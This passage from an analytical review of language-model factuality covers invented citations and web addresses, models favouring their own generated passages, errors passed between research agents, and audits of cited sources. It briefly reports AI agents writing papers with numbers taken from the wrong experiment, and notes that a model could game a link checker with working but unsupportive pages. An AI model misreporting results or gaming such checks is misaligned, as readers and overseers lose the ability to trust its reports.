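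Gemini also improved more on the test with search than on the one without it. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric. These reductions, combined with Gemini 3 Pro's scores, imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 64% on both. On SimpleQA Verified, another test of short answers from memory, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 72.1% between the same two models.

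### Right in a short answer, wrong in a long one

Most closed-book benchmarks test one fact at a time, and a model that answers correctly may still get the same fact wrong in a longer text. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested this with 16 open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

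The researchers chose 600 Wikipedia articles, half from the most viewed and half from the least viewed. For each article, a language model wrote five questions with one clear answer and a longer request that called for all five facts. The researchers checked all 3,600 items by hand and corrected 77. Each model then answered the long request and each short question separately, without documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and its grades matched a human annotator's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

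Most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right in both short and long answers, and nearly all did better on the short questions. For about 73% to 78% of the facts, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong. Every model got both wrong more often than both right. Two wrong answers counted as a match even if the mistakes differed. For example, if the correct dates were 264 to 241 BCE, a model could reply "264 to 243 BCE" to the short question and "264 to 241 AD" in the long answer.

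For the remaining quarter or so of facts, the model was right in one format and failed in the other. Most of these were right only in the short answer, but some were right only in the long one. If a model got 45% of short answers and 38% of long ones right, with mismatches on 25% of facts, it would be right only in the short answer for 16% of facts and only in the long answer for 9%. Some of these mismatches may come from instability that would also appear after rewording a short question.

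Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the growing load of handling several requests at once. Later facts were also wrong more often in FActScore's biographies. But the order of the questions may explain part of the decline. Accuracy on the first facts was higher than most models' average on short questions, which was 50% or less. If a long format only makes recall harder, those first facts must have been easier than average. A question writer working through an encyclopedia article would naturally begin with the basics.

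The study also found that correct facts and errors came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, the chance of another was 57%, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three errors, it fell from 45% to 24%. The researchers interpret this as momentum, with each fact influencing the next. A simpler explanation is that half of the topics were famous and half obscure, so four correct facts are a sign that the model is usually accurate on that topic. Showing momentum would require inserting either a correct or an incorrect sentence into the same answer and checking whether the next fact changes.

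The researchers then switched off model components one at a time to see which ones each answer needed. Short and long answers that matched relied on more similar sets of components than those that did not. This similarity predicted whether a pair matched with 78% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC is more informative, since always predicting a match would be right about three quarters of the time on the full set of facts.

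The long requests named the facts to include, so a model couldn't leave out those it was less likely to get right, as it can in ordinary writing. If models tend to include facts they can recall accurately, ordinary long answers may contain fewer errors per claim than this experiment suggests. All 16 models are also small, so the results don't show how large the mismatch is in models like GPT-6.2 Astra.

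### When documents add nothing

Retrieval can't improve an answer the model would have got right anyway. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in the training text. In the medical study, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the three benchmarks where the model already did well from memory.

How good a search has to be depends on what the model already knows. Let *c* be its accuracy without documents, *g* its accuracy with a good page and *b* its accuracy with a bad one. Retrieval helps only if the share of good pages is greater than

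(*c* − *b*) / (*g* − *b*)

Amirshahi and colleagues' experiment measured all three on health questions. For GPT-5, (81.6 − 43.4) / (98.7 − 43.4) ≈ 0.69, so retrieval would improve accuracy only if more than 69% of the pages were helpful. The threshold is 85% for GPT-4.1, which was the most accurate from memory, and 52% for Phi-4, which was much less accurate. It is 78% for Llama-3-8B, a small model that happened to match GPT-5 from memory on these questions. The threshold depends on a model's accuracy on the questions at hand, and size is only a rough guide to that accuracy.

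These thresholds are approximate because the closed-book figures come from so few answers. They are also too strict for most real searches, where a bad page is more often unhelpful than harmful. Unhelpful pages do less damage, so *c* − *b* is smaller and a smaller share of good pages is needed. False pages are a clear risk, as the half-polluted passages in the pollution experiment showed.

Search also leaves the incentive to guess in place. Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing is still the best strategy when a search finds nothing useful and the grader gives no credit for "I don't know". In a long answer, the need for documents can change from one sentence to the next. A model writing a biography may get the subject's nationality and profession right without documents but depend on them entirely for the year of a minor award.

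## Sources the model made itself

Language models can produce the sources for an answer in four ways. A model can cite a paper or web address that does not exist. It can write a background passage and then answer from it, as some systems instruct it to. In a research agent built from several models, one model writes notes that the next uses as evidence. A search can also return a web page that another model wrote. Readers can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but a finished answer rarely shows when a model wrote its evidence.

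### How a model invents a reference

References follow strict patterns, so a model can write one that looks right even when it has no particular paper in memory. It might start with a surname common in the field, add a title made from the topic's usual words, and finish with a journal that publishes such work. Web addresses also follow patterns, such as a news site's name followed by a date and a few words from a headline. But a model can't predict the exact details of most papers and pages from patterns, just as it can't predict the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument.

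*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found traces of this process in scientific papers. Authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match any known researcher. When a name did match, that researcher had on average 68.8% more publications than those in comparable real references, as one would expect if models invent references using names they have seen often. Models also mix correct and incorrect details of real papers (*CiteAnchor*, 2026).

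In *谁的锅？*, 李 and 梅 (2026) describe a commentary on the aging brain that the journal PNAS retracted in July 2026. Its authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in a medical database, and asked for formatted references. Copilot returned a dozen or so, most of which matched nothing in public databases. A PubMed ID contains no information about a paper's title, so a model that doesn't look it up can only guess.

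### Web addresses that never existed

Models still invent sources when they can search the web, just as they did in the medical study when given retrieved passages. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to open every web address that ten commercial systems cited in their answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. If an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had existed and later disappeared, and they counted addresses without one as invented.

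| System | Addresses | Dead, never archived | Dead, archived earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
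| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of the web addresses they give than ordinary models with search do, at 10.7% against 4.8%. Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, so their average is weak evidence about agents in general. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its addresses, a lower rate than most of the ordinary models.

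Rao and colleagues interpret the last column as a sign of real searching, since a search index can contain pages that have since disappeared. A model could also remember such a page from training. The four zeros mean that the archive had no copy of any of the roughly 110 dead links from those models. They suspect that these models wrote the addresses without using search results. A formatting quirk, such as a tracking tag at the end of every address, might produce the same pattern.

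I doubt the paper's claim that its rates are lower bounds. The archive has not saved every page, so a real page that vanished without a copy counts as invented. The first check also treated server errors and timeouts as dead links. When the researchers later opened 600 addresses with unclear responses in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked, so the first check probably counted some working pages as dead.

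Three newer models answered 2,177 questions written by experts, and 8.2% of the 168,021 web addresses they gave failed to open. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

Dead links are at least easy to correct. Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, a small program that tests an address and checks the archive if the page is missing. They let the three models use it to replace bad addresses while answering 435 of the questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's breakdown of the final answers differs slightly, putting GPT-5.1 at 2.4%, but the improvement is large either way. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged.

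The program tests only whether a page exists, so a model could improve its score by replacing a dead link with a working page that doesn't support the claim.

### Invented references in published papers

Zhao and colleagues estimated how many invented references authors have left in their papers. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, searching for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references cannot be found this way because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references above the rate before language models were widely used.

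By August 2025, the increase in unmatched references was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. Any other change that made references harder to match would inflate this estimate. But fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports AI use as the explanation. Most affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones.

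An audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. That is far fewer than the 8,140 that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The audit left out references without PubMed identifiers, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented paper has no identifier of its own. This probably explains much of the gap. The audit also tested whether the references it flagged were really invented, but not how many it missed.

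Both studies show a steep rise from mid-2024. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Smaller studies found the same trend. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) could confirm only 30 of 464 candidates as invented, which shows how much the count depends on the standard of proof. At one conference, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

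Publishers catch few of these invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderators. In the bioRxiv preprints they traced to journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. In the *Lancet* audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had received no correction or other action. According to *CiteAnchor*, the large AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS used automated reference checks in 2026 and sent the flagged references to human reviewers.

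### Answering from a passage the model wrote

Some systems ask a model to write a background passage before it answers, in order to make better use of what it learned in training. Others combine such a passage with retrieved ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, studied what happens when the two disagree. They built their test cases as follows:

1. For each question, a search step retrieves the best-matching Wikipedia passage, of about 100 words.
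2. A model writes a passage of about the same length on the same question.
3. The model answers the question twice, once from each passage alone. The question stays in the test only if each answer appears word for word in its passage.
4. The researchers keep the questions on which exactly one of the two answers is correct.
5. The model then answers again with both passages in the prompt, in random order.

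The table gives results for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with each model reading its own passages.

| Model | Only its own passage was right | Correct with both passages | Only the retrieved passage was right | Correct with both passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,120 questions | 91.3% | 763 questions | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,337 | 91.9% | 857 | 14.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,441 | 90.2% | 1,336 | 18.6% |
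| Llama-2-7B | 1,423 | 70.8% | 1,381 | 21.5% |

The models could answer each of these questions from one of two passages alone. When given both, they mostly followed the passage they had written themselves, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4 answered 61.5% of its 1,883 questions correctly, slightly more than the 59.5% it would have got by always trusting its own passage.

The same table also supports using generated passages. For all four models, the questions where only the generated passage led to the correct answer outnumbered those where only the retrieved passage did. With GPT-4, generated passages had an even larger lead on a set of trivia questions (1,712 to 681). The single retrieved passage was a weak baseline, though, since a system that retrieves ten or twenty would find more of the answers. Generated passages seem useful for facts that a model recalls reliably, but it is hard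 to tell which facts those are.

To measure the preference, Tan and colleagues take the share of questions on which the model gives the answer from the generated passage, *g*, and the share on which it gives the answer from the retrieved one, *r*:

DiffGR = (*g* − *r*) / (*g* + *r*)

The score runs from −1, if the model always follows the retrieved passage, to 1, if it always follows the generated one. When only the retrieved passage is right, a perfect model would score −1.

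Models may favor their own passages because they prefer text that agrees with their memory. The researchers tested this on questions where a model's closed-book answer differed from the answers in both passages. When only the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 followed its own passage 67.8% of the time and the retrieved one 12.9%, for a score of 0.68. The score on the full set was 0.66, so agreement with memory explains little. The models also preferred passages written by other models, though usually somewhat less strongly than their own. Better retrieval barely reduced the preference. For Llama-2-7B, the score was 0.47 with passages chosen by people and 0.50 with ordinary search results.

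Tan and colleagues propose two causes, one of which is how closely a passage resembles the question. On the trivia set, the generated passages shared about twice as many words with the question as the retrieved ones did (0.37 against 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the preference for generated passages was stronger where the gap was wider. A passage that repeats the question's wording states the answer more directly. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers couldn't get models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it.

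The other cause is completeness. Retrieval systems often cut articles into pieces of fixed length, so a retrieved passage can stop before it finishes its point, while a model writes a complete passage. The researchers tested this by having models write longer passages and cutting those to length. On Natural Questions, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama-2-13B and from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5. On the trivia questions, GPT-3.5's score fell only from 0.64 to 0.57. Cutting at the end of a sentence instead of partway through one made almost no difference, so the effect depends on whether the passage finishes its point. Systems that let a model read whole pages should suffer less from this.

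All four models date from 2023, so the size of the preference may be quite different today. Results from later models are mixed. In Amirshahi and colleagues' health experiment, texts written by a language model to argue for the wrong answer misled GPT-5 far more often than harmful pages written by people. Those texts had a more specific purpose than most web pages, which may explain the gap without any preference for a model's style. Amiraz and colleagues found that real search results usually distracted models more than generated passages did, although those passages contained no answer.

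### Notes passed between agents

Research agents are designed to work from generated text. One model searches and summarizes, another turns the summaries into notes, and another writes the report, often without seeing the original pages. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026. They checked each agent's sentences only against the input that agent had received. A sentence failed if the input did not fully support it, if it relied on input that had no citation, or if its own citations were missing or incomplete.

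| What the agent produced | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Search summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Plan | 22.0% | – | – |
| Draft chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Final report, by the lead agent | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Each figure is the share of sampled sentences or excerpts that contained a mistake. Agents that handled one page at a time had the lowest shares. AI-Q's search summaries, which combine several pages, contained mistakes far more often than the single-page summaries in the other two systems.

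Many failures are small losses of information. A researcher agent in AI-Q noted Berkshire Hathaway's plan to keep its major holdings and cited the company's 1992 shareholder letter, but the lead agent repeated the point without the citation. Another note said that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, but cited a press release that gives only the investment, not the percentage. Agents also pass on worse errors. In one case, a search summary contained an unsupported claim about a new Space Force office, and both the researcher and the lead agent repeated it.

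Hirsch and colleagues then traced faulty sentences in the final reports back to their origins. In AI-Q, they attributed 84.7% of the errors to the lead agent, 14.8% to researchers, almost none to the search summaries and none to the planner. In MS-Agent, they attributed the errors about equally to the lead agent and the chapter writer, and in TrajectoryKit they attributed all of them to the lead agent.

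AI-Q's researcher agents make mistakes in 70.8% of their sentences but account for few of the final errors, partly because of how errors are traced. Tracing starts with the last agent and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher leaves out a citation and the lead agent then uses the uncited note, the error counts as the lead agent's. The breakdown of errors by agent is therefore better evidence of where a check would catch most errors than of where they began.

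About 31% of the final errors in AI-Q were claims that the writing agent's input did not support, and most of the rest were citation problems. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the final errors were unsupported claims, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small model, and Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model matters more than the arrangement of agents, but they did not test this by swapping models. Their automatic judge matched the human verdict on only 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences between agents are unreliable.

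Two changes to AI-Q each raised the share of supported claims in a test on 50 questions. Replacing the researcher agents' notes with excerpts from the pages raised it from 64.5% to 69.7%, and telling the lead agent not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. The reports' quality scores stayed the same. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains are promising but uncertain. The excerpts also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is somewhat stronger evidence that a model writing a report does better with original text than with another model's notes.

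### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

An agent that runs experiments also creates its own sources when it saves the results to files. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers by nine AI agents that had each attempted fifteen open research problems. An automated judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. Annotators tried to trace 211 reported results from 18 papers back to the agents' files and found proper support for 158. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed rather than missing from the files.

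That share may be too high, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one would usually match something and be counted as misattributed. When the researchers altered reported values slightly, for example from 0.4583 to 0.4590, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. At that rate, if all 53 numbers had been invented, about 47 would still have had a match, which is the number the annotators counted as misattributed.

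The kinds of error are better evidence. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another reported the baseline's score as the new method's result. These look like real mix-ups. A reported cost multiplier of 1.57 matched only a log line giving a time of 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence.

Searching the files for a number is a poor check, because it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file, and requires the true value to score better than slightly altered ones. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 had proper support. But most of the numbers it did not certify were also sound, so a failed check is only a reason to look more closely. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted far more of the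 sound numbers than the program did, but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Of the 52 numbers that both the program and the model accepted, 51 were sound.

### AI-written pages that seem to agree

An ordinary search can bring a web page written by a language model into a prompt, with nothing to distinguish it from other results. Search may even favor such pages. Tan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Dai and colleagues, which reports that neural retrievers are biased toward text written by language models. Their own measurements suggest this could happen because the generated passages resembled the question more than Wikipedia's did. But those passages were written for the exact question, so an ordinary AI-written page probably has a smaller advantage.

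Such pages are especially a problem when a reader or a model treats agreement as confirmation. Two pages from the same model can contain the same error because they draw on the same training, and pages from different models can repeat the same mistaken article. Suppose each page has an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. The table shows the chance that agreeing pages are right, given the probability that they all come from one origin.

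| Chance of a single origin | Two pages agree | Five pages agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 86% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

Five agreeing pages are much better evidence than two if the pages are independent, but slightly worse if there is an even chance that they share an origin, because complete agreement among five pages makes a common origin more likely. Counting pages therefore helps only if someone can establish that they are independent.

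False agreement is already building up around invented references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that match no real publication but appear in the reference lists of several papers. An author who looks up such a title will find an entry and may take it as proof that the work exists. An invented reference that enough authors copy would also pass Zhao and colleagues' own check, which accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it consistently. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, reports that some invented references have reached systematic reviews, which doctors use to make treatment decisions.

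## Audits of search assistants and research agents in use

In an audit, researchers put questions to working systems, open the web pages that the answers cite and check whether those pages back the claims. Audits can measure how often a reader who follows a citation will find the claim there, which experiments with planted or edited passages can't do, though such experiments can establish causes. Audit results also reflect common web problems, such as paywalls, dead links and pages that have changed since the search.

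Auditors rarely know what text reached the model, so they can't tell whether an unsupported claim came from a misread page, another page or the model's memory.

The type of system tested also matters. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, separates finished research products, models with built-in search tools, and models that researchers run in an outside framework. According to the paper, scores from different benchmarks can be compared only after accounting for the type of system, the model versions and the definitions of the metrics. Some of the best-known recent figures come from agents that the researchers built, so they describe the models better than they describe any product on sale.

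### Early audits of sentences and whole answers

For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked each of four search assistants 1,450 questions in February and March 2023. The questions ranged from old Google searches to essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. The researchers left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because they did not yet cite sources within their answers.

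Thirty-four crowdworkers read the answers and cited pages and judged support with Rashkin and colleagues' "According to *P*, *s*" test. As in ALCE, citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. The crowdworkers also rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
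|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The often-repeated finding that only about half of the sentences had full support comes from the average recall. YouChat accounts for much of the shortfall because most of its sentences lacked adequate citations. The other three had an average recall of 65%. The standard was also strict, requiring a source for every statement about the world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic".

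Some failures were easy to miss. One answer said the James Webb telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, but the NASA page it cited was about Webb confirming its first exoplanet.

The assistants with the least accurate citations were rated the most useful, and the correlation between citation accuracy and usefulness was −0.96. But this covers only four systems, whose usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points, so it could easily be a quirk of those products. Liu and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. Bing Chat copied its sources most closely, and copied text nearly always matches its source, whether or not it answers the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution.

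Recall was also higher for Google questions with a short answer (63.4%) than for the exam essay questions (44.3%), which no single web page answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that the assistants wrote unsupported sentences when the search found nothing that addressed the question directly. They did not judge whether the sentences were true.

SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues' 2025 audit of medical answers, used an LLM judge instead of crowdworkers. According to *Verifiable by Construction*, it found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported by their sources. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) gives the range as 50% to 90% but describes it as a share of citations. These are very different measures, because one unsupported statement fails a whole response. The 54% pass rate for GPT-4 with web search, mentioned earlier with Kim and colleagues' medical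 study, comes from an early version of this audit and also counts whole responses.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, concludes from SourceCheckup that a working link does not guarantee a supported answer, even when the model has retrieval. It separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action. Citations as usually displayed often show only that the source exists.

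### Fourteen models as research agents

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured the first two of these separately. They gave 14 models the same research agent with web search and told each to write a report with citations. The questions came from DeepResearch Bench, a set of PhD-level research problems, and BrowseComp, which tests persistent browsing for facts that are hard to find. A program then split the reports into sentences, matched them to citations and fetched the cited pages. It ran three checks:

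- **Link Works:** the page opens and has readable content.
- **Relevant Content:** an LLM judge decides whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence.
- **Fact Check:** an LLM judge decides whether the page backs the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

Despite its name, Fact Check measures support rather than truth. A sentence fails if the judge is uncertain.

| Model | Questions with a cited report | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the sentence |
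|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
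| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 commercial models, links nearly always worked and usually led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the sentence that cited it only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who checks only whether a few links look reasonable would therefore think the report is better supported than it is.

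Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet improved by 7 points between versions. Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model here, came second. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the table is more useful for showing the gap between relevance and support than for choosing an assistant now.

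Onweller and colleagues suggest that models trade accuracy for more citations, since OpenAI's models cited the most and scored lower than the best Claude models. GPT-5 Mini cited 1,272 passages and had the lowest score of any commercial model. But the comparison covers so few developers that any other difference between their models would explain the pattern just as well.

The sample also seems smaller than the 130 questions the paper mentions. Every figure in the first column is a multiple of 1/30 (83.3% is 25 out of 30), and some of them are impossible with 130 questions. If each model answered 30 questions, Pixtral Large's results come from five reports.

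Three of the scoring rules probably lower the support figures:

- When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it. A model that meant to source only the last sentence gets several failures.
- The judge compares each cited page with the whole sentence. Suppose a sentence gives a city's population and the length of its metro, citing a census page for one and a transport page for the other. Liu and colleagues would have read the two pages together and passed the sentence. Here each page lacks half of it, so both citations are likely to fail.
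- Uncertain verdicts count as failures, and recent LLM judges tend to err toward rejecting claims. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but report no rate of agreement.

None of this makes the failures imaginary, but it means that "unsupported" here includes many citations that a patient reader would accept.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then varied how much research the agent could do by capping its tool calls, such as searches, at seven levels from 2 to 150. At each level, they measured how often the cited pages supported the sentences that cited them.

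| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 42%, is in percentage points. It averages a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Opus. In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost almost four fifths of its original score and Opus just over a quarter. Because the two results differ so much, their average is a poor guide to how a third model would do.

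The two declines also have different shapes. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls, and another 20 points came between 100 and 150. Opus fell steadily up to 50 calls and then hardly changed. Opus's curve may flatten because the call counts are upper limits, so a model that stops searching early will write much the same report under any higher limit.

Rates of working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so the extra searching did not lead the models to worse pages. Onweller and colleagues' explanation is information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. This would fit the study of agents' own experiment files, where most unsupported numbers seemed to come from the wrong experiment.

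The scoring may also explain the decline. A model that has read more is likely to write sentences that combine several pages, and each page then fails when the judge reads it alone. Judging every sentence against all its citations together, at each level of searching, would show how much of the decline remains. The starting scores are also uncertain, because a report based on two tool calls can't cite many pages. For example, 11 supported citations out of 14 would give a score of 78.6%.

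A report with a lower share of supported citations can still contain more of them. If 79% of the 10 citations in a short report are supported, it has about 8 supported citations. A long report with 60 citations, of which 17% are supported, has about 10, but its reader also has to find the roughly 50 that are unsupported.

### Why other tests find far fewer unsupported claims

Eswaran and colleagues tested five models on 198 questions that users had asked a cryptocurrency assistant the team had built. They compared each claim with everything the assistant's tools had returned, including search results and market data, instead of only the source cited for it. They called a claim "exact" if a tool output stated it, "derived" if it followed by simple reasoning or by adding up figures, and "fabricated" if no tool output supported it. Fabricated claims made up 1.2% to 5.5% of the total.

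GPT-5.2 was in both studies, and so, it appears, was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Model | Cited page supports it (Onweller and colleagues) | Some tool output states it (Eswaran and colleagues) | Some tool output states or implies it (Eswaran and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 66.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 61.7% | 94.6% |

The two studies used different questions and tools, so the difference between the columns isn't an exact measure of the standard's effect. But for GPT-5.2, counting only directly stated claims removes most of the gap. The remaining third of its claims required some inference, and a strict judge who sees only one page would reject many of them. The studies also differ on claims that the model took from one page but cited to another, which pass Eswaran and colleagues' test but fail Onweller and colleagues'.

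A developer who wants to know whether a model makes things up should check its answers against everything the model read. The result for the cited page alone is more useful to a reader, who has only that page.

Eswaran and colleagues also report that 87% to 97% of claims had a citation attached, whether or not the source supported the claim. They call this measure "citation preciseness", which is easily confused with citation precision.

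A claim can match a tool's output and still mislead. One answer gave a token's all-time high as $0.195 without mentioning that another of the agent's tools had returned $0.1812. A classifier built from human annotations found this kind of failure in 5.6% of GPT-5.2's answers. It also flagged 10.6% for misreading the question or answering only part of it, and 10.1% for leaving out an important risk or mechanism.

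The agent around the model can matter as much as the model. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source research agents on the English half of DeepResearch Bench. One of them, Smolagents, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues, whose instructions required citations in a set format, found that the same model's citations held up 54% of the time. In *DREAM*, Smolagents had a citation score of only 4.78 because it rarely tied claims to particular sources, but it had the highest factuality score of the three agents.

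### Claims backed by exact quotations

When a citation points to a whole web page, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. *Verifiable by Construction* tested a stricter format, in which the model copies a short quotation from its source after every claim. The researchers built the system themselves, so this is not an audit of a product, but they knew exactly what each model had read.

They had GPT-4o mini write 222 questions that could be answered from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. One model selected the relevant sections for each question, and all 14 models under test received those sections. A program checked that each quotation appeared in its source, allowing for small formatting differences. An LLM judge then saw only the question, the claim and the quotations, and decided whether the quotations supported every point of the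 claim.

For claims that failed, the researchers also searched the same sections for better quotations. The table gives results for nine of the models, as shares of all their claims.

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotations fully back the claim | Fully backed after adding better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
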